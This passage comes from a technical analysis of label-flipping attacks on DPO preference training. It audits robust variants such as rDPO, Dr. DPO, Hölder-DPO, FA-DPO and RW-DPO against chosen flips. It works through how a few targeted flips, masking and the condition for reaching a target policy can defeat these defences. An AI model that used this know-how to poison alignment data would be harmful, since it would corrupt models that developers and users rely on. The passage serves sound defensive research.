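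This holds for every set $S$ and every setting of the parameters, and no average over chance is involved. Suppose the developer has even guessed the right rate, $\varepsilon=K/n$. With $\bar v_S$ for the mean feature difference of the flipped comparisons and $\bar v$ for the mean of the whole dataset, the error becomes

$$\frac{\beta K}{1-2\varepsilon}\,(\bar v_S-\bar v).$$

The correction is exact if the flipped comparisons look like an average sample of the data, as random flips do in expectation. The more the flipped comparisons differ from the average, the larger the remaining error.

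Without correction, the error would be $\beta\sum_{S}v_i$. rDPO subtracts a share of the dataset's total and then multiplies the result by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Each flip the attacker chooses therefore counts 1.25 times as much at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.5 times as much at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 5 times as much at $\varepsilon=0.4$.

A developer could leave out the denominator without changing where the loss has its minimum, but the flips would still move the trained model just as far. Each flip would shift the gradient by only the usual $\beta v_i$, but the curvature of the loss, which determines how strongly the comparisons resist changes to the parameters, would be multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$.

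The correction cancels some attacks. If the flipped comparisons have three times the average feature difference, in the same direction, then setting $\varepsilon=0.06$ exactly cancels flips on 2% of the data. This may be the case when an attacker only wants to weaken the dataset's overall tendency, such as a preference for longer answers, but it usually isn't when the attacker has a narrow target. If the combined push of the flips is at right angles to that of the whole dataset, every positive $\varepsilon$ makes the error larger.

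The amplification also fits a result about privacy. A developer may flip labels at random, at a known rate, so that nobody can tell what an individual annotator answered. Zhou and colleagues prove that corruption is harder to handle if it comes after this step than if it comes before. In the log-linear calculation, if an attacker corrupts labels before the privacy step, those labels are randomly flipped along with everyone else's, and the correction restores each chosen flip to its normal strength on average. If the attacker corrupts labels after the privacy step, the correction multiplies the strength of each chosen flip by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

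Luo and colleagues ran simulations where they knew the true parameters. They measured the relative error, which covers both the size and the direction of a preference, and the angle error, which covers only the direction.

| Simulated flips | Relative error, DPO | Relative error, rDPO | Angle error, DPO | Angle error, rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.632 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Dependent on a feature unrelated to the true preference | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.591 | 0.592 |

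Flips that depended on a feature moved the direction of the learned preference further from the truth, and rDPO did not correct this. It mainly corrected the strength of the preference, which random flips weaken. No attacker chose these flips, so the simulation tests the assumption of a uniform flip rate rather than the worst case.

### Twenty comparisons out of a thousand

A small example shows how a correction can make matters worse. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 comparisons are between the same two answers, A and B, and that A honestly wins 16 of them (80%). Suppose also that the other 980 comparisons carry no information about this pair, so training can fit it freely. If a share $q$ of the pair's recorded labels favours A, the minimum of the rDPO loss puts A's probability of winning at

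$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac12+\frac{q-\frac12}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The second form shows that, for a single pair, the correction multiplies the recorded share's distance from 50% by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. This is correct after random flips, which pull every share towards 50%.

If each label has a 2% chance of flipping, A's expected share is $0.98\times80\%+0.02\times20\%=78.8\%$, and the correction restores it to 80% on average. In about two datasets out of three, none of the 20 labels flips, and the correction overshoots slightly to 81.3%.

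Now suppose an attacker flips 12 of A's 16 wins. Those 12 labels are 1.2% of the dataset, fewer than the random flips would reverse, but flipping them leaves A with 4 wins out of 20.

| Flips | Recorded share for A | Assumed $\varepsilon$ | Share for A after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 2% of the data | 78.8% (expected) | 0.02 | 80% |
| Chosen, 1.2% of the data | 20% | 0 (plain DPO) | 20% |
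| Chosen, 1.2% of the data | 20% | 0.012 | 19.3% |
| Chosen, 1.2% of the data | 20% | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Chosen, 1.2% of the data | 20% | 0.2 | 0% |

Correcting with the true overall flip rate of 1.2% moves the answer slightly further from the truth, and a more cautious rate moves it much further. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, 12 flips distort the gradient as much as 13.5 flips would in plain DPO. Random flips at 2% would hit 12 or more of these 20 labels in fewer than one dataset in a quadrillion, so a guarantee about typical draws does not apply to this dataset.

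Most labels in the dataset are right, but 12 of the 20 labels for this pair (60%) are wrong. Knowing that local rate would not make the correction work, because the attacker flipped only A's wins. To recover A's original 80% win rate, a developer would have to know that 75% of A's wins were flipped and none of B's, then divide A's recorded 20% by the quarter of its wins that remained. The developer couldn't learn this from the 20 labels alone, because honest annotators who preferred B could have produced the same ones.

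Anyone who repeats this calculation should check the sign in the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints rDPO's loss with a plus sign and no denominator. That formula is label smoothing, known for DPO as cDPO, and it has the opposite effect because it multiplies the distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ it would put A at 26% after the attack, which is a little closer to the truth, though B still wins. After random flips at 2%, label smoothing at the true rate would lower A's share from 78.8% to 77.6% instead of restoring it. In the language-model test by Luo and colleagues, cDPO had an average win rate of 36.8%, below plain DPO's 40.7%.

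### Assuming a higher flip rate

A developer who suspects an attack may want to raise $\varepsilon$, but doing so strengthens the false majority on a pair whose majority the attacker has overturned. No value of $\varepsilon$ below one half can bring A back above 50%. At 0.2, the top of the range that the *Guide* recommends, the fitted policy would never prefer A. Above 0.2, the loss for this pair has no minimum, and training would push the two answers apart without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this divergence in their proofs by capping the size of the weights.

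The correction also distorts pairs that nobody has tampered with. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it turns an honest share of 80% into 87.5%, and with $\varepsilon=0.2$ into 100%. When Luo and colleagues ran their simulation without any flips, rDPO had a relative error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO. A developer who corrects for an attack that didn't happen can therefore lose considerable accuracy.

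### Collecting more data

Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the error from $\bar v_S-\bar v$ if the attacker flips the same share of them. Suppose the dataset in the example grows a hundredfold and the attacker still flips 1.2% of it, all in the same way. A then wins 400 of 2,000 recorded comparisons, and the correction at $\varepsilon=0.012$ again gives 19.3%. The sampling error on A's recorded share falls from about 9 percentage points to 0.9, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

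An attacker who can flip only 12 labels in total has much less effect. A would keep 1,588 of its 1,600 wins, or 79.4% of its comparisons with B. But this holds only if the new data includes more comparisons between A and B. If the developer collects 99,000 comparisons on other subjects, the 12 flips still reverse the result between A and B.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that subjectivity, inconsistent judgement and changes of mind persist however many preferences a developer collects, so more data may not fix even the errors that no attacker caused. Random flips at a known rate do average out, so this objection concerns noise that lacks the structure rDPO requires.

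### Tuning the rate on held-out comparisons

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that $\varepsilon$ is known. In practice, they propose choosing it by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out comparisons. On Anthropic's data they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and kept 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, whose labels may also contain flips.

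Some theory supports using noisy labels for validation. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels. With 1,000 held-out items, the measured accuracy overstates the expected accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 percentage points, with 99% probability. Their proof assumes that label errors depend only on an item's true class, and that items in each class receive the correct label more often than any other label. rDPO makes the same kind of assumption, so validation on noisy labels fails under the same attacks as rDPO.

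In the example, the held-out data also contain the attacker's labels. A policy that correctly prefers A agrees with about 20% of the held-out labels for this pair, and a policy that prefers B agrees with about 80%. Every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.2 produces a policy that prefers B, so accuracy on this pair is the same for all these values and can't be used to choose between them. A score based on predicted probabilities would be best at $\varepsilon=0$, because plain DPO predicts a 20% chance that A is preferred, which exactly matches the recorded share. The developer would conclude that the data need no correction. With enough data, such a score is also best at $\varepsilon=0$ when the flips are random, since an uncorrected model best predicts uncorrected labels.

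*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes such a failure in image classification. About 40% of the labels were wrong in both the training and the validation data, and the errors depended on the image. One classifier scored 45.9% on the noisy validation set but 69.9% on clean labels. A worse classifier scored higher on the noisy set and would have been selected.

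Clean validation labels remove the bias from the comparison between values of $\varepsilon$, but they don't help if no value works. Luo and colleagues tuned every method in their main simulations on clean validation data, and rDPO's angle error still matched that of DPO. Clean labels are also of limited use in practice because a random sample contains few of the comparisons that a narrow attack targets. If the developer in the example paid trusted experts to relabel 100 random comparisons, about two would be between A and B.

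## Find out which corruption the other robust methods cover

rDPO has several rivals, and their authors mean different things by "robust". Yang and colleagues set the standard for a defence against chosen flips: it must limit the damage for every set of at most $K$ flips. They write that earlier robust versions of DPO mainly address random noise or shifts in preferences. To see which of these a given method covers, a reader can compare the corruption its paper defines with the theorem and with the flips used in the experiments.

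Most of the methods change each comparison's weight in the gradient. In DPO, comparison $i$ has weight $1-p_i$, where $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$ is the probability that the current model gives to its recorded label.

### One flip rate for every comparison

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed in 2023, assumes that every recorded label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$. It averages the loss of the recorded label and that of the reversed one:

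$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{recorded}}+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}=L_{\text{recorded}}+\varepsilon\,z_{\text{recorded}}.$$

cDPO adds a penalty for favouring the recorded winner, whereas rDPO adds a bonus. The weight becomes $1-p_i-\varepsilon$, which is zero when the model gives the recorded label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and negative above that, so the model never becomes very confident.

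For a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes the cDPO gradient by $(1-2\varepsilon)\beta v_i$, compared with $\beta v_i$ in DPO. cDPO therefore reduces the influence of honest labels as well as that of the attacker's flips.

Luo and colleagues point out that if the flip rate is known and uniform, the exact loss is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)p_i+\varepsilon(1-p_i)]$, and the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it.

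*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a variant of DPO that scores each segment of a response. It considers preferences that flip with a fixed probability and scores that shift by a random amount between 0 and 1. No attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt in either case.

### Less weight for labels that the model contradicts

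Another group of methods uses the model being trained to find suspect labels. If most labels are right, a partly trained model's predictions should match most of them, and the labels that don't match are suspect.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, built Dr. DPO on this idea. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i^{1/\beta'}\Big),$$

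and its gradient multiplies DPO's weight for each comparison by $p_i^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. At the default $\beta'=1$, the method simply maximises the average probability of the recorded labels, whereas DPO maximises the average log-probability. The paper gives an example with two comparisons whose log-probabilities are −0.1 and −1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$ the first gets a multiplier of about 2 and the second almost 0. With the default they would get 1.4 and 0.6.

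The "Dr." stands for "distributionally robustifying". Distributionally robust optimization normally trains a model against the worst distribution of data within some distance of the recorded one. Dr. DPO instead selects the nearby distribution on which the model already does best. This makes sense for discarding bad labels, but it undermines the paper's guarantee. The theorem states that the loss on an ideal, correctly labelled distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling term. However, the proof puts an upper limit on the expected log-likelihood, which gives a lower limit on the loss, and the theorem needs an upper one. The theorem is supposed to cover the unaltered distribution too, but in the paper's own example the average loss of the two comparisons is 0.55 and their Dr. DPO loss is only 0.17.

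Dr. DPO works well against random flips. Wu, Xie and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data and reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. At 40%, the model trained with Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% for rDPO, 55.3% for cDPO and 55.2% for DPO.

Hölder-DPO reduces the weight of contradicted labels more sharply. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, minimise

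$$-\frac{1+\gamma}{n}\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i p_i^{1+\gamma},$$

with $\gamma=2$ by default. Differentiating this gives each comparison a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p_i^{\gamma}(1-p_i)^2$. The table compares the methods' weights, scaled so that a comparison on which the model is undecided has weight 1.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ |
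|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.90 | 2.13 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Fujisawa and colleagues use the influence function, which measures how fast the trained parameters change as the share of flipped data rises from zero. They prove that Hölder-DPO is what statisticians call redescending, meaning that the influence of a flipped comparison goes to zero as the honest model's probability for the flipped label goes to zero. For DPO, cDPO and rDPO, the influence levels off above zero. Fujisawa and colleagues put Dr. DPO in the same group, but this is doubtful because the weight Dr. DPO gives a comparison also goes to zero as $p_i$ does.

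The result applies to fewer attacks than "vanishing influence" suggests. It covers only the first few flips, starting from a model that has already learned the honest preferences, and only the extreme case where that model gives the flipped label almost no probability. Flips keep much of their influence on comparisons where the model gives both labels similar probability, because Hölder-DPO gives those comparisons the most weight.

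### Masking

If an attacker flips most of the labels on one subject, the model can learn the flipped labels and contradict the honest ones that remain, so these methods mistake the honest labels for errors. Statisticians call it masking when a group of bad records escapes detection by moving the fit towards itself.

In the earlier example, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has 20 between A and B, and 12 chosen flips cut A's wins from 16 to 4. DPO converges to a 20% chance that A is preferred. At that point, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO, with their default settings, multiply DPO's weights by factors four times as large for B's labels as for A's. This moves the fit further towards B, which reduces the weight of A's four labels again, and the process repeats.

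The next table gives the probability that minimizes each loss. For Dr. DPO with $\beta'>1$, the odds at the minimum are the recorded odds raised to the power $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$.

| Method | A's fitted chance, no attack | A's fitted chance, 12 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 20% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 74% | 26% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 94% | 6% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | approaches 100% | approaches 0% |
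| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | approaches 100% | approaches 0% |

In every row the two chances add up to 100%. The losses treat A and B alike, so when the counts change from 16–4 to 4–16 the answer changes to its mirror image. (In practice training stops before any probability reaches 0% or 100%.)

Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO reduce the weight of contradicted labels, which strengthens whichever side is ahead, so the outcome depends on whether the attacker gets past a tie. They undo the attack after 5 flips, when A still leads by 11 to 9, but complete it after 7, when B leads by 11 to 9. They also help against flips scattered over many subjects, if honest comparisons with similar features outnumber the flipped ones. In that case it makes no difference whether an attacker or chance picked the flips, but a careful attacker would concentrate them.

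The weights also can't distinguish the two kinds of label at the start of training. At the first step the model equals the reference model, so $p_i$ is one half for every comparison and all the weights are equal. The first step therefore goes in the same direction as in plain DPO on the poisoned data. Later weights depend on what the model has learned from those same labels.

The assumptions behind Hölder-DPO don't exclude masking. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model with the honest parameters gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This holds best when annotators agree, but an attacker can overturn even a unanimous pair by flipping 11 of 20 labels. Their contamination model also allows less damage than overwriting labels does, because it is a form of Huber contamination and leaves the honest part of the data intact. If 1.2% of the data were flipped labels for this pair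 under that model, A would have about 15.8 wins per 1,000 comparisons and B about 16.0. An attacker who overwrites the same number of labels leaves A with 4 wins and B with 16.

Masking does further harm if a developer uses the model to clean the data. Hölder-DPO estimates the share of flipped labels and marks that share of the comparisons for removal, starting with those to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the example, A's four remaining wins would be among the first marked.

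The method finds random flips much better. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels reversed, 93% of the comparisons it marked were real flips, although it estimated the flip rate at only 24%. On Anthropic's original data, it estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Among the examples it removed, Fujisawa and colleagues found many prompts that a model should refuse, but where both responses gave the information. These labels may be inconsistent without being flipped, and removing them leaves less data on a sensitive subject.

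### A separate flip probability for each comparison

The instance-dependent loss of December 2025, FA-DPO, drops the assumption of a uniform rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues give comparison $i$ its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ and minimise

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i(1-p_i)\big],\qquad \varepsilon_i=\sigma(\langle\omega,h_i\rangle+\omega_0).$$

The vector $h_i$ contains the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, likelihoods under the model and implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the weights $\omega$. If $\varepsilon_i$ rises above one half, the comparison trains the model to prefer the response labeled as worse, so FA-DPO can correct a label as well as ignore it.

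They prove that the loss has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data if the flip probabilities are right. They also prove that gradient descent finds the right $\omega$ quickly if the language model already predicts honest preferences correctly. Each theorem assumes what the other is meant to establish, and neither shows that the language model and $\omega$ can be learned together from corrupted data.

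Still, they tested much more than uniform noise. They built a logistic model on features of this kind and flipped every comparison that the model gave a flip probability of at least 0.8, adjusting the model so that 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. FA-DPO then had to learn the pattern from the lengths alone. With 40% flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 66.6% for the best other method. An attacker who flipped labels according to length might well fail against FA-DPO.

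An attacker who selects comparisons by subject is more likely to succeed, because the features do not include the subject. If the flipped comparisons have ordinary lengths and likelihoods, the estimated flip probability will be close to the overall rate for every comparison. With $\varepsilon_i=0.012$, the fitted chance for A after the attack is 19.3%, the same as under rDPO.

Adding the subject to the features wouldn't be enough to identify the better response. The loss fits A's recorded 20% share of wins equally well with any flip probability from 0 to 0.2, which implies that B is better, or from 0.8 to 1, which implies that A is. The features are also the same whichever response won, so the model can't represent an attacker who flips only A's wins. Xu, Ye and colleagues train the language model briefly before they first fit the flip probabilities, which favours the explanation that the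 early model learned. On a masked subject, the early model has learned the attacker's labels.

### A separate reliability weight for each comparison

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't need features to explain the flips. It gives each comparison a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and minimises the sum over all comparisons of

$$-\log\big[w_i\,p_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i)\big]+P(w_i).$$

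A weight of 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss, a weight of one half makes the comparison irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. The penalty $P$ is zero at $w_i=1$ and rises as the weight falls, but it levels off, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite.

The method first trains a model with ordinary DPO. For each comparison, it then subtracts the recorded loser's reward from the recorded winner's and divides the difference by a measure of how much these differences spread across the dataset, chosen so that outliers hardly affect it. If the result is above $-c$, for a chosen constant $c$, the comparison keeps a weight of exactly 1. If it is below $-c$, the comparison gets a lower weight. The method then retrains the model with the new weights and repeats the cycle.

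Luo and colleagues first work out how accurately one can tell whether a single label was flipped. Even someone who knew the honest preferences exactly, and thought a flip as likely as not, would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the reward difference. That is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3. Identifying every flip among $n$ comparisons requires differences that grow roughly like $\log n$, which is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

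They then prove that in a linear model the method recovers the direction of the honest preferences and identifies which clear-cut comparisons were flipped, even if a fixed share of all labels is flipped. This goes further than the other guarantees here because the choice of which labels to flip can depend in any way on the content of the comparisons, but not on how individual annotators happened to answer. They say the closest earlier theory, for a 2024 method called R3M, requires the share of flipped labels to shrink towards zero as the data grow.

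RW-DPO depends on an initial DPO fit that already points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues describe an attack that breaks this condition. Suppose honest preferences follow one direction in feature space and the attacker wants another. The attacker flips exactly those comparisons on which the two directions disagree. Apart from close calls, the recorded labels look as if honest annotators had held the attacker's preferences. DPO moves towards the attacker's direction, and RW-DPO, which starts from there, stays near it. If the feature differences spread evenly in all directions, the flipped share is the angle between the two directions divided by 180°, so flipping 10% of the labels is enough to imitate a preference 18° away from the honest one.

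The proofs and the experiments also use different settings. The main theorems require a very small cut, which none of the reported runs has. Another result covers some settings with a larger cut, but not the language-model runs, which reduce the weight of suspect labels but never reverse them.

Luo and colleagues ran RW-DPO in the same simulations of random and feature-dependent flips as rDPO. They also simulated flips only on clear-cut comparisons, those with a reward difference of at least 3.5. The table gives the angle error in radians. The last column gives the share of the extra error, relative to training on clean labels, that RW-DPO removed.

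| Simulated flips | Clean labels | DPO | RW-DPO | Extra error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10–40% | 0.150 | 0.383 | 0.378 | 2% |
| Dependent on an unrelated feature, 10–40% | 0.153 | 0.591 | 0.566 | 6% |
| On clear-cut comparisons only, 5–10% | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 81% |

The method flagged 95% of the clear-cut flips and only 0.8% of the honest labels. The lower flip rates explain part of the difference between the rows, but even at a 10% rate, RW-DPO removed only 28% of the extra error from feature-dependent flips. At 40%, no method recovered the direction. The clear-cut design also limited flips to at most about 40% of the eligible comparisons so that the direction could still be identified. An attacker who wants to mask the flips would flip more than half of those comparisons.

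In the example of A and B, the initial fit agrees with all 16 labels for B, including the 12 flipped ones, so all 16 keep their full weight. The method could reverse or reduce the weight of only the four remaining labels for A, which are all honest.

In the language-model test, which used only random flips, RW-DPO had a win rate of 53% to 55% against DPO trained on clean labels. Its flags were much less reliable than in the simulations. They identified about 30% of the flips, and at most half of the flagged labels had been flipped.

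### Robustness to a different population

WDPO and KLDPO are distributionally robust in the usual sense, and they address a different problem. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), the labels correctly record what the annotators preferred, but the people who later use the model want something else. The training objective is

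$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_P[\text{DPO loss}],$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the training data and $\rho$ is the largest shift to allow for. KLDPO measures the shift $D$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and WDPO by the Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of moving probability from one data point to another.

In practice KLDPO gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\text{loss}_i/\tau)$, which equals $p_i^{-1/\tau}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the comparison's label. Comparisons with higher loss therefore get more weight, the reverse of Dr. DPO. If the model gives an honest label a probability of 95% and a scattered flip 5%, then at $\tau=1$ the flip gets 19 times the weight of the honest label. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used values of $\tau$ between 0.005 and 0.1 in their largest experiments, and at 0.1 an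 increase of 0.5 in the loss multiplies the weight by about 150.

On a masked subject, the same rule gives more weight to the honest labels, because they have the high loss. KLDPO would put A's chance at 33% for $\tau=1$ and at 47% for $\tau=0.1$, compared with 20% under DPO. It moves every pair towards an even split but never past it, so B stays ahead. Dr. DPO and KLDPO perform worst in opposite situations. Both weight a label only by how well the model fits it, and a poor fit can mean either a flipped label or one of the few honest labels left.

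WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the data. The set of distributions in WDPO's definition can include some with reversed labels, because the label is part of each data point. But the penalty relies on derivatives, which describe the effect of small changes, so it may not capture the effect of a label jumping from one value to another.

The guarantee doesn't extend to poisoned data either. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that for a log-linear policy, the trained parameters approach, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, the best robust parameters for distributions near the one that produced the data. If an attacker has flipped labels, the data comes from the poisoned distribution, so more data brings the model closer to the best robust policy for that distribution.

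The honest distribution may still be close enough to the recorded one for the method to include it when taking the worst case. In the example, the divergence between them is only 0.017. If it is included, the average honest loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, but an average over 1,000 comparisons can stay low while the model is wrong about the 20 that the attacker cares about.

The experiments test preference shift, the paper's stated subject, and the main ones include no flipped labels. In one, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it as the preferences shifted towards anger. DPO got much worse, while WDPO and KLDPO held steady.

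### The audit table

The last column of the table applies the test of Yang and colleagues, a guarantee for every set of at most $K$ flips.

| Method | Corruption it assumes | What its authors or later work prove | Flips or shifts tested | Does it cover an attacker who selects comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Random flips at one rate | The loss is an upper bound on the exact loss for that rate | Random flips, feature-dependent flips | No. It weakens flipped and honest labels equally |
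| Dr. DPO | Wrong rankings, with correct data at a limited distance | A bound on the log-likelihood, which does not limit the loss | Random flips, up to 40% | No. It may resist scattered flips but amplifies a masked majority |
| Hölder-DPO | A share of flipped data that the honest model finds very unlikely | The first flips lose their influence as the honest model becomes certain they are wrong | Random flips, up to 40% | No. It fails in the same way as Dr. DPO |
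| FA-DPO | Flip probabilities that depend on length, likelihood and implied reward | Same minimum as on clean data, if the flip probabilities are right | Feature-dependent flips, up to 40% | Only if the attacker's choices follow the modelled features |
| RW-DPO | Any content-dependent set of flips that leaves the first DPO fit pointing the right way | Recovery of the preference direction and of clear-cut flips in a linear model | Simulated random, feature-dependent and clear-cut flips; random flips in a language model | Partly. The guarantee lapses if the flips turn the first fit |
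| WDPO, KLDPO | Correct labels from a population unlike the later users | Convergence to the best robust policy around the recorded data | Shifts in preference | No. Reversed labels are outside their purpose |

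## Estimate how far chosen flips can move the model

A training method with no guarantee against chosen flips may still be good enough if an attacker can do little with the labels they can reach. The attacker's influence depends on how closely their flips push the model in the same direction and how strongly the remaining comparisons counteract that push. For a log-linear policy trained with DPO, a developer can estimate much of this before training, because each flip shifts the gradient by a constant $\beta v_i$.

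### Random pushes mostly cancel, chosen pushes add up

Suppose the two responses in every comparison differ only in warmth of tone, and every feature difference has length 1. People preferred the warmer response in half of the comparisons. If 100 labels flip at random, about 50 flips push the model towards warmth and 50 towards coolness, with a typical imbalance of $\sqrt{100}=10$. An attacker who flips 100 comparisons that the warmer response won gets a total push of 100 towards coolness. It would take about 10,000 random flips to produce a typical imbalance of that size.

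Real preferences usually lean one way. If the warmer response had won 80% of the comparisons, 100 random flips would push the model towards coolness by a total of about 60, which is not much less than the attacker's 100. But this push only weakens the preference the model learns from the dataset. At the start of training, each honest comparison contributes $-\tfrac12\beta v_i$ to the gradient, and random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ add $\varepsilon\beta\sum_i v_i$ on average. The total is the honest gradient multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is shorter but has the same direction.

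Later in training the comparisons carry unequal weights, and the learned direction can drift. Luo and colleagues note that it stays exactly unbiased if the features are Gaussian (normally distributed) and the flips are independent of them. Such data is balanced on either side of the honest preference, so the flips don't tilt the fit. In their simulations, DPO's relative error rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.36 at 10% random flips and 0.87 at 40%, largely because the learned preference became weaker. The angle error also rose, which is compatible with an unbiased direction because a weaker signal leaves more room for sampling error. Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

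With Gaussian features, flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the honest preference also left the direction intact. With skewed features, such flips changed the direction, and DPO's angle error grew from 16° at 10% flips to 58° at 40%. Features computed from text may not be Gaussian, so a developer can expect random flips to leave the direction only roughly intact.

In their October 2026 paper on defences, Yang and colleagues trained log-linear DPO on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, with clean labels and with 30% of the labels flipped in each of three ways. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean-label policy and each flipped-label policy, over 100 candidate responses per prompt.

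| How the 48,000 flips were selected | Divergence from the clean policy |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.041 |
| Longest feature differences | 0.155 |
| Aimed at a target policy | 0.289 |

The aimed flips produced seven times the divergence of the random ones. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the change in parameters, so the aimed flips moved the parameters roughly 2.7 times as far. The gap is much smaller than in the example of warm and cool answers because, at a rate of 30%, random flips already weaken every preference considerably. Some of the random flips had no effect because the two responses had identical features in 35,256 of the comparisons.

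A long feature difference is not enough to make a flip useful to the attacker. Only 42% of the aimed flips were among the 30% of comparisons with the longest differences.

### The condition for reaching a target policy

An attacker may want training to end at a target policy, with parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues worked out what this takes in their ICML 2026 paper on attacks. They sum the DPO loss over the dataset and add a small penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, for moving away from the reference model. The penalty ensures that the loss has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero.

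Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target. It shows how strongly the honest labels would pull a model away if it were already there. Flipping a set $S$ of comparisons adds the same pushes at every setting of the parameters, so training ends at the target exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in S}\beta v_i=-g^\dagger.$$

The attacker's problem is therefore to find existing comparisons whose pushes cancel the clean gradient at the target.

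The earlier example, in which A won 16 of 20 comparisons with B and no others bore on the pair, shows the condition at work. Let $v$ be A's features minus B's, and leave out the penalty. At a target where A has a 20% chance of winning, each of A's wins contributes $-0.8\,\beta v$ to the gradient and each of B's wins contributes $+0.2\,\beta v$. The total is $(-12.8+0.8)\,\beta v=-12\,\beta v$. Each flipped win for A adds $\beta v$, so the attacker needs exactly 12 flips. In general, moving an isolated pair from an honest share $p$ to a target share $q$ takes

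$$K=m\,(p-q)$$

flips, where $m$ is the number of times people compared the two answers.

With many features, the pushes are unlikely to match $-g^\dagger$ exactly, but the attacker can accept an approximate match. If the pushes miss $-g^\dagger$ by a distance $\varepsilon$, the trained parameters are within $\varepsilon/m_0$ of the target, where $m_0$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a small miss in the gradient can leave the model far from the target. In the Stanford experiment, the aimed flips left only 9% of the target gradient uncancelled. The target was 40.3 units from the clean model, but the trained model ended up only 30.7 units from the clean model, so it was still at least 9.6 units from the target.

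### Budgets too small for any attack

A simple bound follows from the length of the pushes. The cap on feature length keeps every push to at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least

$$K\ge\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips for an exact hit. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ lowers this to $(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$. In the example the bound is $6\lVert v\rVert$. It equals the true number, 12, if A and B differ as much as the features allow, but falls to 6 if $v$ has length 1.

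Because $g^\dagger$ comes from the summed loss, doubling the dataset while keeping the same mix of comparisons makes $g^\dagger$ about twice as long. For a fixed target, the bound therefore grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. Yang and colleagues point out that lowering $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a given $g^\dagger$ takes more flips. But apart from the penalty, a lower $\beta$ also weakens the honest comparisons. The number of flips in the example is 12 for every $\beta$.

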